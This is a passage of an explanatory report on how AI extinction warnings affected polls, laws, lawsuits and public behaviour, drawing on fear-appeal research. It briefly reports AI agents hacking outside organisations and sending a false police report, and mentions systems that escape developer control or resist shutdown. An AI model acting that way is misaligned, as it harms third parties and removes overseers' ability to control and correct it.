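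Quinnipiac's result is good evidence that the September warnings did not turn people against AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of extinction, because someone newly afraid that AI will kill everyone in ten years may still expect it to be useful at work tomorrow. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, gives a different impression. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same week of warnings. Both titles could be consistent with Quinnipiac's result if people became more worried about distant dangers but expected the same from AI in daily life. The increase in concern may also have other causes, particularly since it began before September.

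Longer-running polls show how hard it is to separate the effect of a warning from that of other events at the time. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%. The pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in Time and the one-sentence statement on extinction all appeared between those last two polls, but GPT-4 was also released then, and millions of people used a chatbot for the first time. The figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%, over a period that included a bestselling book about extinction and a call to prohibit superintelligence.

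Concern about extinction, by contrast, declined after April 2023. On 3 April, five days after Yudkowsky's article, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked 1,989 people the same question in November, the total was 43%. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36% in a sample of 1,110, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

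A ten-point fall is hard to explain by chance. General unease about AI persisted during those twenty months while fear of extinction declined, so the two can move independently. The YouGov series also began during a wave of warnings, so its decline is a reason for caution about polls from September 2026. Measuring the effect of Coxon's thread accurately will require a survey from 2027.

### Liberals and conservatives

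The clearest change in YouGov's series is a widening gap between liberals and conservatives. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Among conservatives, it hardly moved, from 45% to 44%.

The warnings alone don't explain this well. Coxon's thread reached people of all opinions, and some well-known conservatives, including Ted Cruz, repeated the alarm. If hearing the claim were enough, conservatives should have become more worried too. They may have heard the warnings and discounted them, perhaps because President Trump dismissed fears of extinction and opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. Liberals who dislike the president had an incentive to believe them. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of Americans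 disapproved of how he was handling AI. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it.

The division also began before September. In a YouGov poll from February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that some kind of technology would end the human race. The question did not mention AI, and party is not the same as ideology, so these numbers can't be added to the series. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that Democrats used to trust AI more than Republicans did. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. By August 2026, attitudes had shifted along party lines, and the share of all Americans who were angry about AI had risen from 19% to 30%.

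Worry about jobs could explain some of the general hostility. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. When Pew asked about the next 20 years, the share rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. People who dislike AI because it threatens their work may give gloomier answers to every question about it, including questions about extinction. Opposition to data centres may have the same effect, but it is so bipartisan that it does little to explain why liberals and conservatives moved apart.

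Age may explain part of the political division. Attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement, and Gallup (2026) found the change especially strong among young adults. Ortutay and Sanders also found people under 30 more concerned about the pace of development than people over 60. Young Americans tend to be more liberal, so a change among the young would also appear as a change among liberals.

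Experience with the technology is another possible explanation. In YouGov's survey of causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 poll, concern was also higher than average, at 49%, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI. These results suggest that ignorance isn't the only source of fear, but they don't show that using AI causes it, because people who follow AI closely are more likely both to use it and to come across the warnings. Rutgers found that daily users were about as worried as everyone else, though its question was about AI in general.

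The partisan divide over AI looks larger or smaller depending on the question. In the Public First poll, 70% of those who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats but 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In a study by Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI.

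Since 2023 American opinion on AI has moved towards the party division that Critch and Krueger feared, but most Democrats and most Republicans still want the government to keep AI under human control. About four in ten Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better.

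## What have the warnings changed in law and policy?

It is hard to establish that the warnings had a large effect on law and policy, because in the same few years ChatGPT became popular, AI agents began breaking into other people's computers, and voters turned against data centres. Campaigners credit the warnings with putting the danger on governments' agendas, while critics blame them for hasty and harmful rules, but both assume the effect was large. Most supporters of both American parties want the government to keep AI under human control, although governments often don't do what most people want.

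### How to tell whether a warning caused a rule

A law that comes after a warning may have had other causes. It helps to check whether the law, or the politician behind it, cites the warning. The timing also has to fit, and the date officials began drafting matters more than the signing date. Something else, such as an incident, ChatGPT's popularity or fear for jobs, might have been enough to produce the law without the warning.

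None of these checks is conclusive. Politicians may quote a famous scientist to support a decision they had already made, or act on a fear they would be embarrassed to mention. The check for other causes matters most and is the hardest to carry out, because nobody can know what would have happened in 2023 without the open letters.

Even when a policymaker clearly cites a warning, it can be unclear which danger worried them. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) describes interviews with early signers of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect the apocalypse that parts of it warned about. One signer, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, disagreed with almost every line. A minister who cited the letter could likewise have been worried about extinction, propaganda or lost jobs.

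### The summit at Bletchley Park

The day after the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared in May 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was "looking very carefully at this". A week later it announced an international summit on AI safety. On 18 June it appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce. As Weiss-Blatt and colleagues recount, Hogarth had recently proposed that governments confine work on "God-like AI" to a secure "island" and outlaw it everywhere else. In a speech a few days before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement on extinction in full, though he added that people didn't need to lose sleep over the risk.

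Sunak's AI summit has a clearer link to the warnings than any other government action. He cited the statement himself, and the dates fit. ChatGPT's success doesn't explain why three of the four discussions of risks dealt with matters related to extinction, though it might have been enough to make him hold a summit on AI, since he also wanted to attract the industry to Britain. The link to the taskforce is weaker, because the government had announced it, with £100 million, in April, before the statement appeared. The warnings probably affected who led the taskforce and what it worked on more than whether it existed.

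At Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories included the United States and China, but the declaration did not oblige them to do anything. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. The warnings helped to create this institute. It can't stop a company from releasing a model, but it can test one, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, and so check some later warnings.

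### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the UK's AI Safety Summit. It required developers who used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model to tell the government about it and share the results of their safety tests. The order justified this by the danger that such models could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or could escape human control through deception, but it did not mention extinction.

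Causes other than the warnings are easier to identify for Biden's executive order than for the Bletchley summit. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT and the open letters, and the order's long passages on bias and workers' rights continued that work. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it had given him more to worry about. The scientists' warnings may well have influenced the reporting rule, but Biden would probably have signed an order on AI without them.

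The reporting rule lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised this in their platform the previous summer, calling the order dangerous and an obstacle to innovation.

### Europe's threshold

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, when few people outside the field had heard of large language models. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, so it was a poor fit for models with no fixed purpose. Officials began working on rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed, and member states included some in the position they adopted in December 2022. The rules therefore can't have originated with the 2023 letters.

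The warnings may have influenced the final text of the EU's AI Act. In April 2023 a dozen members of the European Parliament responded to the pause letter, rejecting its more alarmist statements but agreeing that powerful AI needed political attention. The Act, which legislators agreed on that December, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its examples of such risks include models that copy themselves and problems with human control. ChatGPT's popularity would have been enough to prompt a chapter on general-purpose models, but those examples come from the literature on losing control of AI.

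A rough formula shows how large the threshold is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, so a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, needs

C ≈ 6 × N × D

OpenAI trained GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, using about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. The European threshold is roughly 32 times that figure, and the American one was over 300 times. Legislators chose computing power because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. Because computing power is a crude measure of danger, the Act lets the Commission add models below the threshold and lets developers argue that a model above it is not risky.

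European officials now have a chance to use the EU's AI Act. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the EU's AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about agents that hacked outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

### California's two bills

The Center for AI Safety published the statement on extinction in 2023, and its political arm co-sponsored California's bill SB 1047 the following year. The bill dealt with catastrophes such as mass deaths, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on vital infrastructure. A bill with those sponsors and aims is hard to imagine without the warnings. ChatGPT's popularity alone would more likely have led to bills about cheating and deepfakes, and California did have many deepfake bills.

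Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts to recommend something better. Their report informed SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The new law still addresses catastrophic risks but drops the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

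| Rule | Models covered | Main requirements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Report training to the government and share safety-test results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations, for the "systemic risk" rules | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The rules for these models have applied since August 2025 |
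| SB 1047 (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire outside auditors | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, with the strictest duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety policy, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Newsom signed it |

### "Exaggerated", according to the House of Lords

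Three months after the Bletchley summit, the Communications and Digital Committee of Britain's House of Lords disagreed with the government's priorities in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). According to the Society for Computers and Law, the committee found that apocalyptic fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. It was more worried about cyberattacks, terrorist content, disinformation and images of child sexual abuse.

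The committee also thought the fear had already distorted policy. Antoniou (2024) writes in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* that the committee criticised the government for putting disproportionate emphasis on safety and risking missed opportunities. UKAuthority's *Lords urge government to be less cautious about AI* reports that the committee saw a "real and growing" risk that regulation would stifle the market, and feared that a few companies would take control of it.

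The committee called the fears "exaggerated" but didn't dismiss catastrophe. It thought catastrophic risks less likely than the others, but said that nobody could rule them out because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and uncontrollably, and there were no indicators to give early warning. It therefore called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, a stronger measure than anything agreed at Bletchley. These positions are consistent, since a risk can be smaller than campaigners claim and still large enough to justify a test. But the lack of early indicators also makes it hard to know how far the fears were exaggerated, and the committee's judgement wasn't based on any measurement.

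### Vance in Paris

On 11 February 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He said nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He repeated the charge that large companies ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration, and three days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

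The warnings gave Vance something to argue against, but he would probably have opposed new rules without them. His party already opposed most regulation of business, and the administration wanted to stay ahead of China. Either reason would have been enough. He spoke after the Bletchley summit and cited it, but that is weak evidence that the warnings provoked a backlash.

### The order that Trump called off

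In the spring of 2026 the same administration came close to adopting its own testing system. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that could find and exploit software flaws, prompted the effort. Binkley and O'Brien (2026), in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, report that in April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks about the model. Officials then drafted an executive order under which companies could voluntarily submit their most advanced models to national-security agencies up to 90 days before release.

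Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May, but he called it off when executives were already travelling to Washington for the ceremony. He said, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the change to a last-minute campaign by David Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, and to calls from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Sacks feared that voluntary testing would become a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could make it compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they supported the order.

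Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, but he now owned an AI company and lobbied against even voluntary tests. Republicans were divided too. More than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week urging Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release.

Twelve days later Trump signed a weaker order. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* that the order lets the government review powerful new models for national-security risks for up to 30 days before launch, if the company agrees. The administration was responding to Anthropic's own warning about hacking, which the company supported with test results. This administration had not acted on talk of extinction, which had been louder and had gone on much longer.

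### A secret framework and a public lunch

Officials finished the details of the review on 3 August but did not publish them, and met the companies privately the next day. The length of the review is also unclear, since SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) gives it as at least 30 days, and only for models with the most advanced hacking abilities. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules.

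SiliconANGLE connects the meeting to the summer's incidents, especially the break-in at Hugging Face, after which members of Congress called for a government "kill-switch". Those incidents may have made the talks more urgent, but they can't have caused the review, which Trump ordered in June, before the July break-in.

By late September the warnings had become much louder. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to slow down. On 29 September Trump hosted a White House lunch for Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and others. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that he and the companies signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters. *Trump Hosts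 AI CEOs to Discuss Safety Standards* (hcs_$reboot, 2026), a Slashdot summary of a Reuters report, adds that the standards include independent audits and safeguards to keep AI systems from hacking other systems.

Trump made it clear that he would go no further, promising never to stifle the technology. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate it. *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted to rename AI "super intelligence", the term campaigners use for what they want to ban.

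The timing suggests that the warnings helped bring about the lunch. But the warnings coincided with a series of disclosures about agents hacking outside organisations, and the accord's safeguards address hacking. An accord about extinction would presumably have limited how capable the models could become, and nobody reported such a limit.

### Sanders's proposed ban

In early September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would go much further. Common Dreams reports that the bill would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI, meaning programs that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

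On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could endanger humanity's future. He and Casar had announced the bill the week before, so it was not a response to Coxon. Older warnings are a more likely cause, such as the call to prohibit superintelligence, which had appeared eleven months earlier.

Opposition to data centres dominated the election season, and in December 2025 Sanders had called for a moratorium on building them. This opposition may have been enough to produce a bill of some kind. It would explain a pause on AI development, which would reduce demand for data centres, but not a permanent ban on a hypothetical kind of AI, which only people who fear superintelligence have a reason to ask for.

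The definition would be difficult to apply. A developer would have to build a system to show that it resists shutdown, and a system that surpassed human cognition but let people turn it off might not count. The federal agency would have to settle such questions. Congress had passed no such law by mid-November, but *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) notes that Democrats had just won back control of Congress and were stressing the need to regulate AI.

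### The technopanic argument

A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. In their May 2024 paper for the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, Weiss-Blatt and colleagues argue that alarming predictions about AI have caused one, and that this panic leads to bad law.

Critics of the warnings argue that stories about the end of humanity attract readers, so newspapers compete to print them. An editor at the Guardian, for example, said that an article on AI's worst cases had five times as many readers as one on its best cases. In the critics' view, politicians then feel pressure to respond, and they aim their rules at the most prominent harm, which may not be the most likely. Rules to match an extinction threat would be drastic, such as licences to develop models, caps on computing power, and devices in chips that monitor their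 use. The critics say these rules would discourage useful work, particularly on models that anyone can download, and might require worldwide surveillance.

They compare this with the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War and domestic spying after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also recall that in 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century was over unless a single world government controlled all the major weapons. Nobody followed his advice, and they credit voluntary cooperation for humanity's survival. Russell's remedy was too drastic, but governments did not rely on goodwill. Most countries have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is binding and requires those without nuclear weapons to accept inspections.

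The evidence that the warnings influenced politicians is mostly about what they proposed. Legislators had introduced more than 90 AI bills by the summer of 2023, and by April 2024 there were nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress. These counts include every kind of AI bill, and most bills never become law. A report for the State Department compared advanced models to weapons of mass destruction and proposed outlawing models above a certain level of computing power. But the department commissioned the report in November 2022, months before the open letters, and the government did not adopt the proposal. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, but over privacy. Senator Josh Hawley, who proposed a licensing system, spoke of privacy, children and foreign adversaries.

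Ian Hogarth's appointment in Britain is a better example, since he had proposed outlawing private work on the most powerful systems. However, Britain did not adopt his plan to confine that work to a secure facility he called "the Island". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues concede that most governments had yet to act on such proposals, and that politicians who threatened strict controls were often thinking of more mundane risks.

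They offer even less evidence that rules have discouraged innovation. Their main example is the small size of Europe's digital industry, which they attribute to precautionary regulation. But Europe's technology companies were small before the AI Act, and they also have less investment to draw on and a market divided by language.

### Strong words and weak rules

Supporters of regulation can reply that governments have mostly adopted weak rules or none in the two and a half years since the paper appeared. Biden's reporting rule is gone. Newsom vetoed the stricter Californian bill and signed the milder one. The federal review and the September accord are both voluntary. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accuses the companies of fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation" and then crying for help when the dangers arrive. The EU's AI Act is the main exception, but its restrictions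 on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, come from a proposal made before the warnings became famous.

This reply is strong against the claim that extreme rhetoric normally produces extreme law, but weaker against the more cautious claim that it could, because SB 1047 passed both houses of California's legislature and needed only the governor's signature to become law. The reply should also trouble campaigners, who have persuaded many people that the danger is serious but have secured very little binding law.

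An administration that had promised not to get in the industry's way provided the clearest case of a government disrupting useful products. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to partners it had vetted. Gioino describes a letter in which five Democratic senators asked what standards and legal authority officials were using, and warned that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones could become unavailable without notice. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University said that this "helter-skelter approach" had a chilling effect on the industry, though he thought price was a bigger reason for choosing Chinese models.

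Weiss-Blatt and colleagues were therefore right that hurried government action can damage useful technology. But officials acted on national-security grounds after a model showed a dangerous ability in tests, and they had no published rules to follow. Under a law like those that opponents of the "panic" resisted, Anthropic might have known in advance what it had to do.

### Company leaders' warnings in court

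On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets private groups ask a judge to end an unlawful or unfair business practice. The groups also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which in law means interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

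The complaint takes part of its evidence from the companies' own leaders. According to Bot Mutiny, it quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and that there would be great companies in the meantime, as well as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites Musk, and that the groups argue no other industry may treat developing products "that could kill us all" as inevitable.

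Courts usually don't accept an out-of-court statement as proof that what it says is true, but they make an exception when the plaintiff is suing the party that made it. Even so, these quotations don't prove that AI is dangerous, because Altman was half joking and Amodei was giving a personal probability for an outcome he didn't define. The quotations are much better evidence of what the executives believed. That matters in court because a company that knows of a risk and goes ahead is harder to defend than one that could not have foreseen it. The companies' lawyers could reply that the warnings were speculation or showmanship, as the companies' critics already say.

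The groups cite incidents as well as warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the break-in at Hugging Face, then alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, tried to hack a New Mexico university's digital library, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

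These incidents might have been enough for a lawsuit about hacking, but the groups want the court to declare five practices unlawful. Two of these are deploying systems that hack other people's computers and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control, and for both the groups can cite things that have already happened. They also object to recursive self-improvement and to developing superintelligence. The worst harm from these lies in the future, so the groups have to rely much more on the executives' predictions.

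The case may not reach these arguments, because since 2004 California has allowed private parties to sue under the statute only if they have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, and the companies are likely to dispute that.

Other lawsuits similarly combine claims of present harm with fears about future AI. Florida sued OpenAI in June, accusing it of harming children and giving information to school shooters. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Claims Journal reports that they want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. That part of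 the remedy comes from the warnings about superintelligence, since the harms the states allege don't depend on self-improving models.

Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports another lawsuit, in which AI users in Florida and California accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. An executive who thinks the technology is dangerous can therefore be sued both for building it anyway and for agreeing with rivals to wait. The safest advice a company's lawyers can give executives is to say less about the danger. The public would then lose one of its few sources of information about what the people building these systems expect.

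## How do people act on frightening messages?

Companies may soon want their executives to say less about the dangers of AI, but campaigners want the public to hear more about them and act. Since the 1950s, psychology researchers have studied whether fear makes people act by testing fear appeals, messages that try to change beliefs or behaviour by describing a threat. Most of this work aimed to learn how to get people to stop smoking, drive safely or attend cancer screening. Hardly any of it concerns AI, so the best evidence comes from research on health campaigns, climate change and tornado warnings.

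### Threat and efficacy

The standard account, the extended parallel process model, holds that people who meet a frightening message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to reach them. They lose interest if the threat seems slight. Otherwise they consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. According to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026), people who see a workable response try to control the danger, for instance by looking for information or planning to get vaccinated, while those who see none try to control their fear by avoiding the message, playing it down or rejecting it. For example, a smoker who thinks she can quit may call a helpline after seeing a picture of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, but one who has failed to quit five times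 may turn the packet over to avoid the picture.

Jacob Coxon's thread warning of extinction gave most readers nothing to do, as his critics complained, so the model predicts that many of them joked about it, scrolled past or decided that it was marketing. The model may also help explain why a quarter of American voters think extinction by AI is likely but don't treat it as a political priority, though that pattern could have other causes.

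### A meta-analysis of 248 samples

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. In each experiment, one group saw a fear appeal and a comparison group saw something less frightening. The scores measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive d means that people moved in the direction the message recommended.

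| Messages | Samples | d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 92 | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 154 | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| About the environment or society | 13 | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
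| High fear compared with moderate fear | 21 | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

An overall d of 0.29 is a fairly small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

These results support a mild version of the standard account. Messages with a statement about efficacy worked about twice as well as those without one, but both kinds worked, so the stronger claim that fear without a remedy backfires looks wrong. On this evidence, Coxon's thread was probably less effective than it could have been, but it is unlikely to have backfired.

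The studies with efficacy statements may differ from the rest in other ways that could explain the difference. Single experiments that compared both kinds of message are better evidence, and the meta-analysis includes several. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment on smokers' intentions to quit, d was 0.81 when the message stressed efficacy and −0.01 when it didn't, with almost 280 people in each comparison.

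Once a message was moderately frightening, adding more fear made no detectable difference. If this also holds for AI, a campaigner who has already alarmed an audience about hacking or engineered viruses may gain little by also warning of extinction. But the interval around this estimate is wide, and presumably few of the experiments involved a threat nearly as large as human extinction.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared messages that stressed only the severity of a threat with messages that stressed the reader's own risk as well. The first kind improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour, whereas the second kind did change behaviour. A warning that AI could kill everyone describes an extremely severe threat, and it logically includes the reader. But many people expect AI to affect society much more than it affects them, so they may not feel personally at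 risk.

The meta-analysis has not ended the argument among researchers. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-old dispute in which opponents hold that fear appeals make people defensive and work only in rare cases. Some of the disagreement is about how well averages describe individual experiments. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no kind of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired. However, chance could not explain about 85% of the variation between their results, and fear appeals clearly backfired in some individual experiments.

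People also often change their minds without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, concludes that fear improved attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the 54 articles measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine.

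### Dire messages about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison than smoking, because it threatens everyone, much of the harm lies in the future, and nobody can prevent it alone. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that dire warnings about climate change conflict with many people's belief that the world is basically just. A story in which innocent children suffer for what others did contradicts this belief, and some people protect the belief by doubting the story.

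Two small experiments tested whether dire warnings about global warming can backfire. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes one in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about how just they thought the world was, then read an article on global warming that ended with either catastrophe or possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical about global warming after the dire ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the other, in which 45 people online unscrambled either sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or sentences with the opposite meaning. A frightening video then made those who had unscrambled the sentences about a just world more sceptical than the others,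 and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

The experiment with 45 people had only about 22 in each group, and many experiments that try to influence people by having them unscramble sentences have failed when others repeated them. The students may have responded more to the solutions in the hopeful article, which the dire one lacked, than to its tone.

A far larger experiment gave more mixed results. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One described the effects of climate change in gloomy terms meant to cause negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about climate change on social media. They could also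 do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out certain numbers, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page.

The gloomy text raised willingness to share by 12.1%, the largest gain of the eleven interventions, and even people who mostly didn't believe in climate change became more willing. But it reduced support for climate policy among people whose initial belief was below about 65 on a scale of 100. It also seemed to reduce the number of pages people completed to have trees planted. That last result may have little to do with fear, because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and people may have run out of patience. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time taken, some of the interventions still reduced tree planting.

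So fear made people more willing to share a message on the subject, but it didn't persuade doubters or get anyone to work harder. The message was a mild sentence about how much people could reduce their food emissions by giving up meat and dairy at two meals out of three. The experiment therefore shows that frightened people are readier to share, but not that people prefer to share frightening sentences.

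### From smoking and climate to AI

Coxon's thread spread much further than earlier, more measured warnings, as we would expect from the climate experiment, though luck and public anger may also explain it. The loss of policy support could matter more for AI than for the climate. Participants in the climate experiment had an average belief of about 86 out of 100, so those put off by the gloomy text were a minority. Only about a quarter of American voters think extinction by AI is likely. The two questions aren't equivalent, but a message that works on believers and repels doubters is a worse choice when most of the audience doubts. However, many people who don't expect extinction already want AI development to slow down, which helps campaigners.

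Efficacy is the hardest part to apply to AI. A smoker can quit, and people who are worried about the climate can at least eat less meat, but somebody who stops using chatbots has no noticeable effect on whether a company trains a larger model. The useful actions are mostly political, such as writing to a legislator or joining a campaign. Many of these only have to be done once, which the meta-analysis suggests is an advantage. But unlike a vaccination, which protects the person who gets it, a letter achieves nothing unless many others write too and the politician then acts. Another of the eleven interventions, a text about successful collective action, may help here. It raised support for climate policy, at least among people who already believed in the problem to some degree.

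The threats in most health experiments are also well established. Nobody seriously disputes that smoking causes cancer, whereas estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from almost zero to near certainty. Readers who reject a warning about AI may be avoiding their fear, as the model predicts, or may have looked at the evidence and found it weak. Campaigners who attribute every rejection to fear make the theory impossible to refute.

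### False alarms

Critch and Krueger compared alarmism about AI to the boy who cried wolf. The best data on whether people stop listening after false alarms come from tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that expected deaths from American tornadoes were 12% to 29% higher where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms didn't predict whether people took shelter. Most had a poor idea of how often the warnings were wrong.

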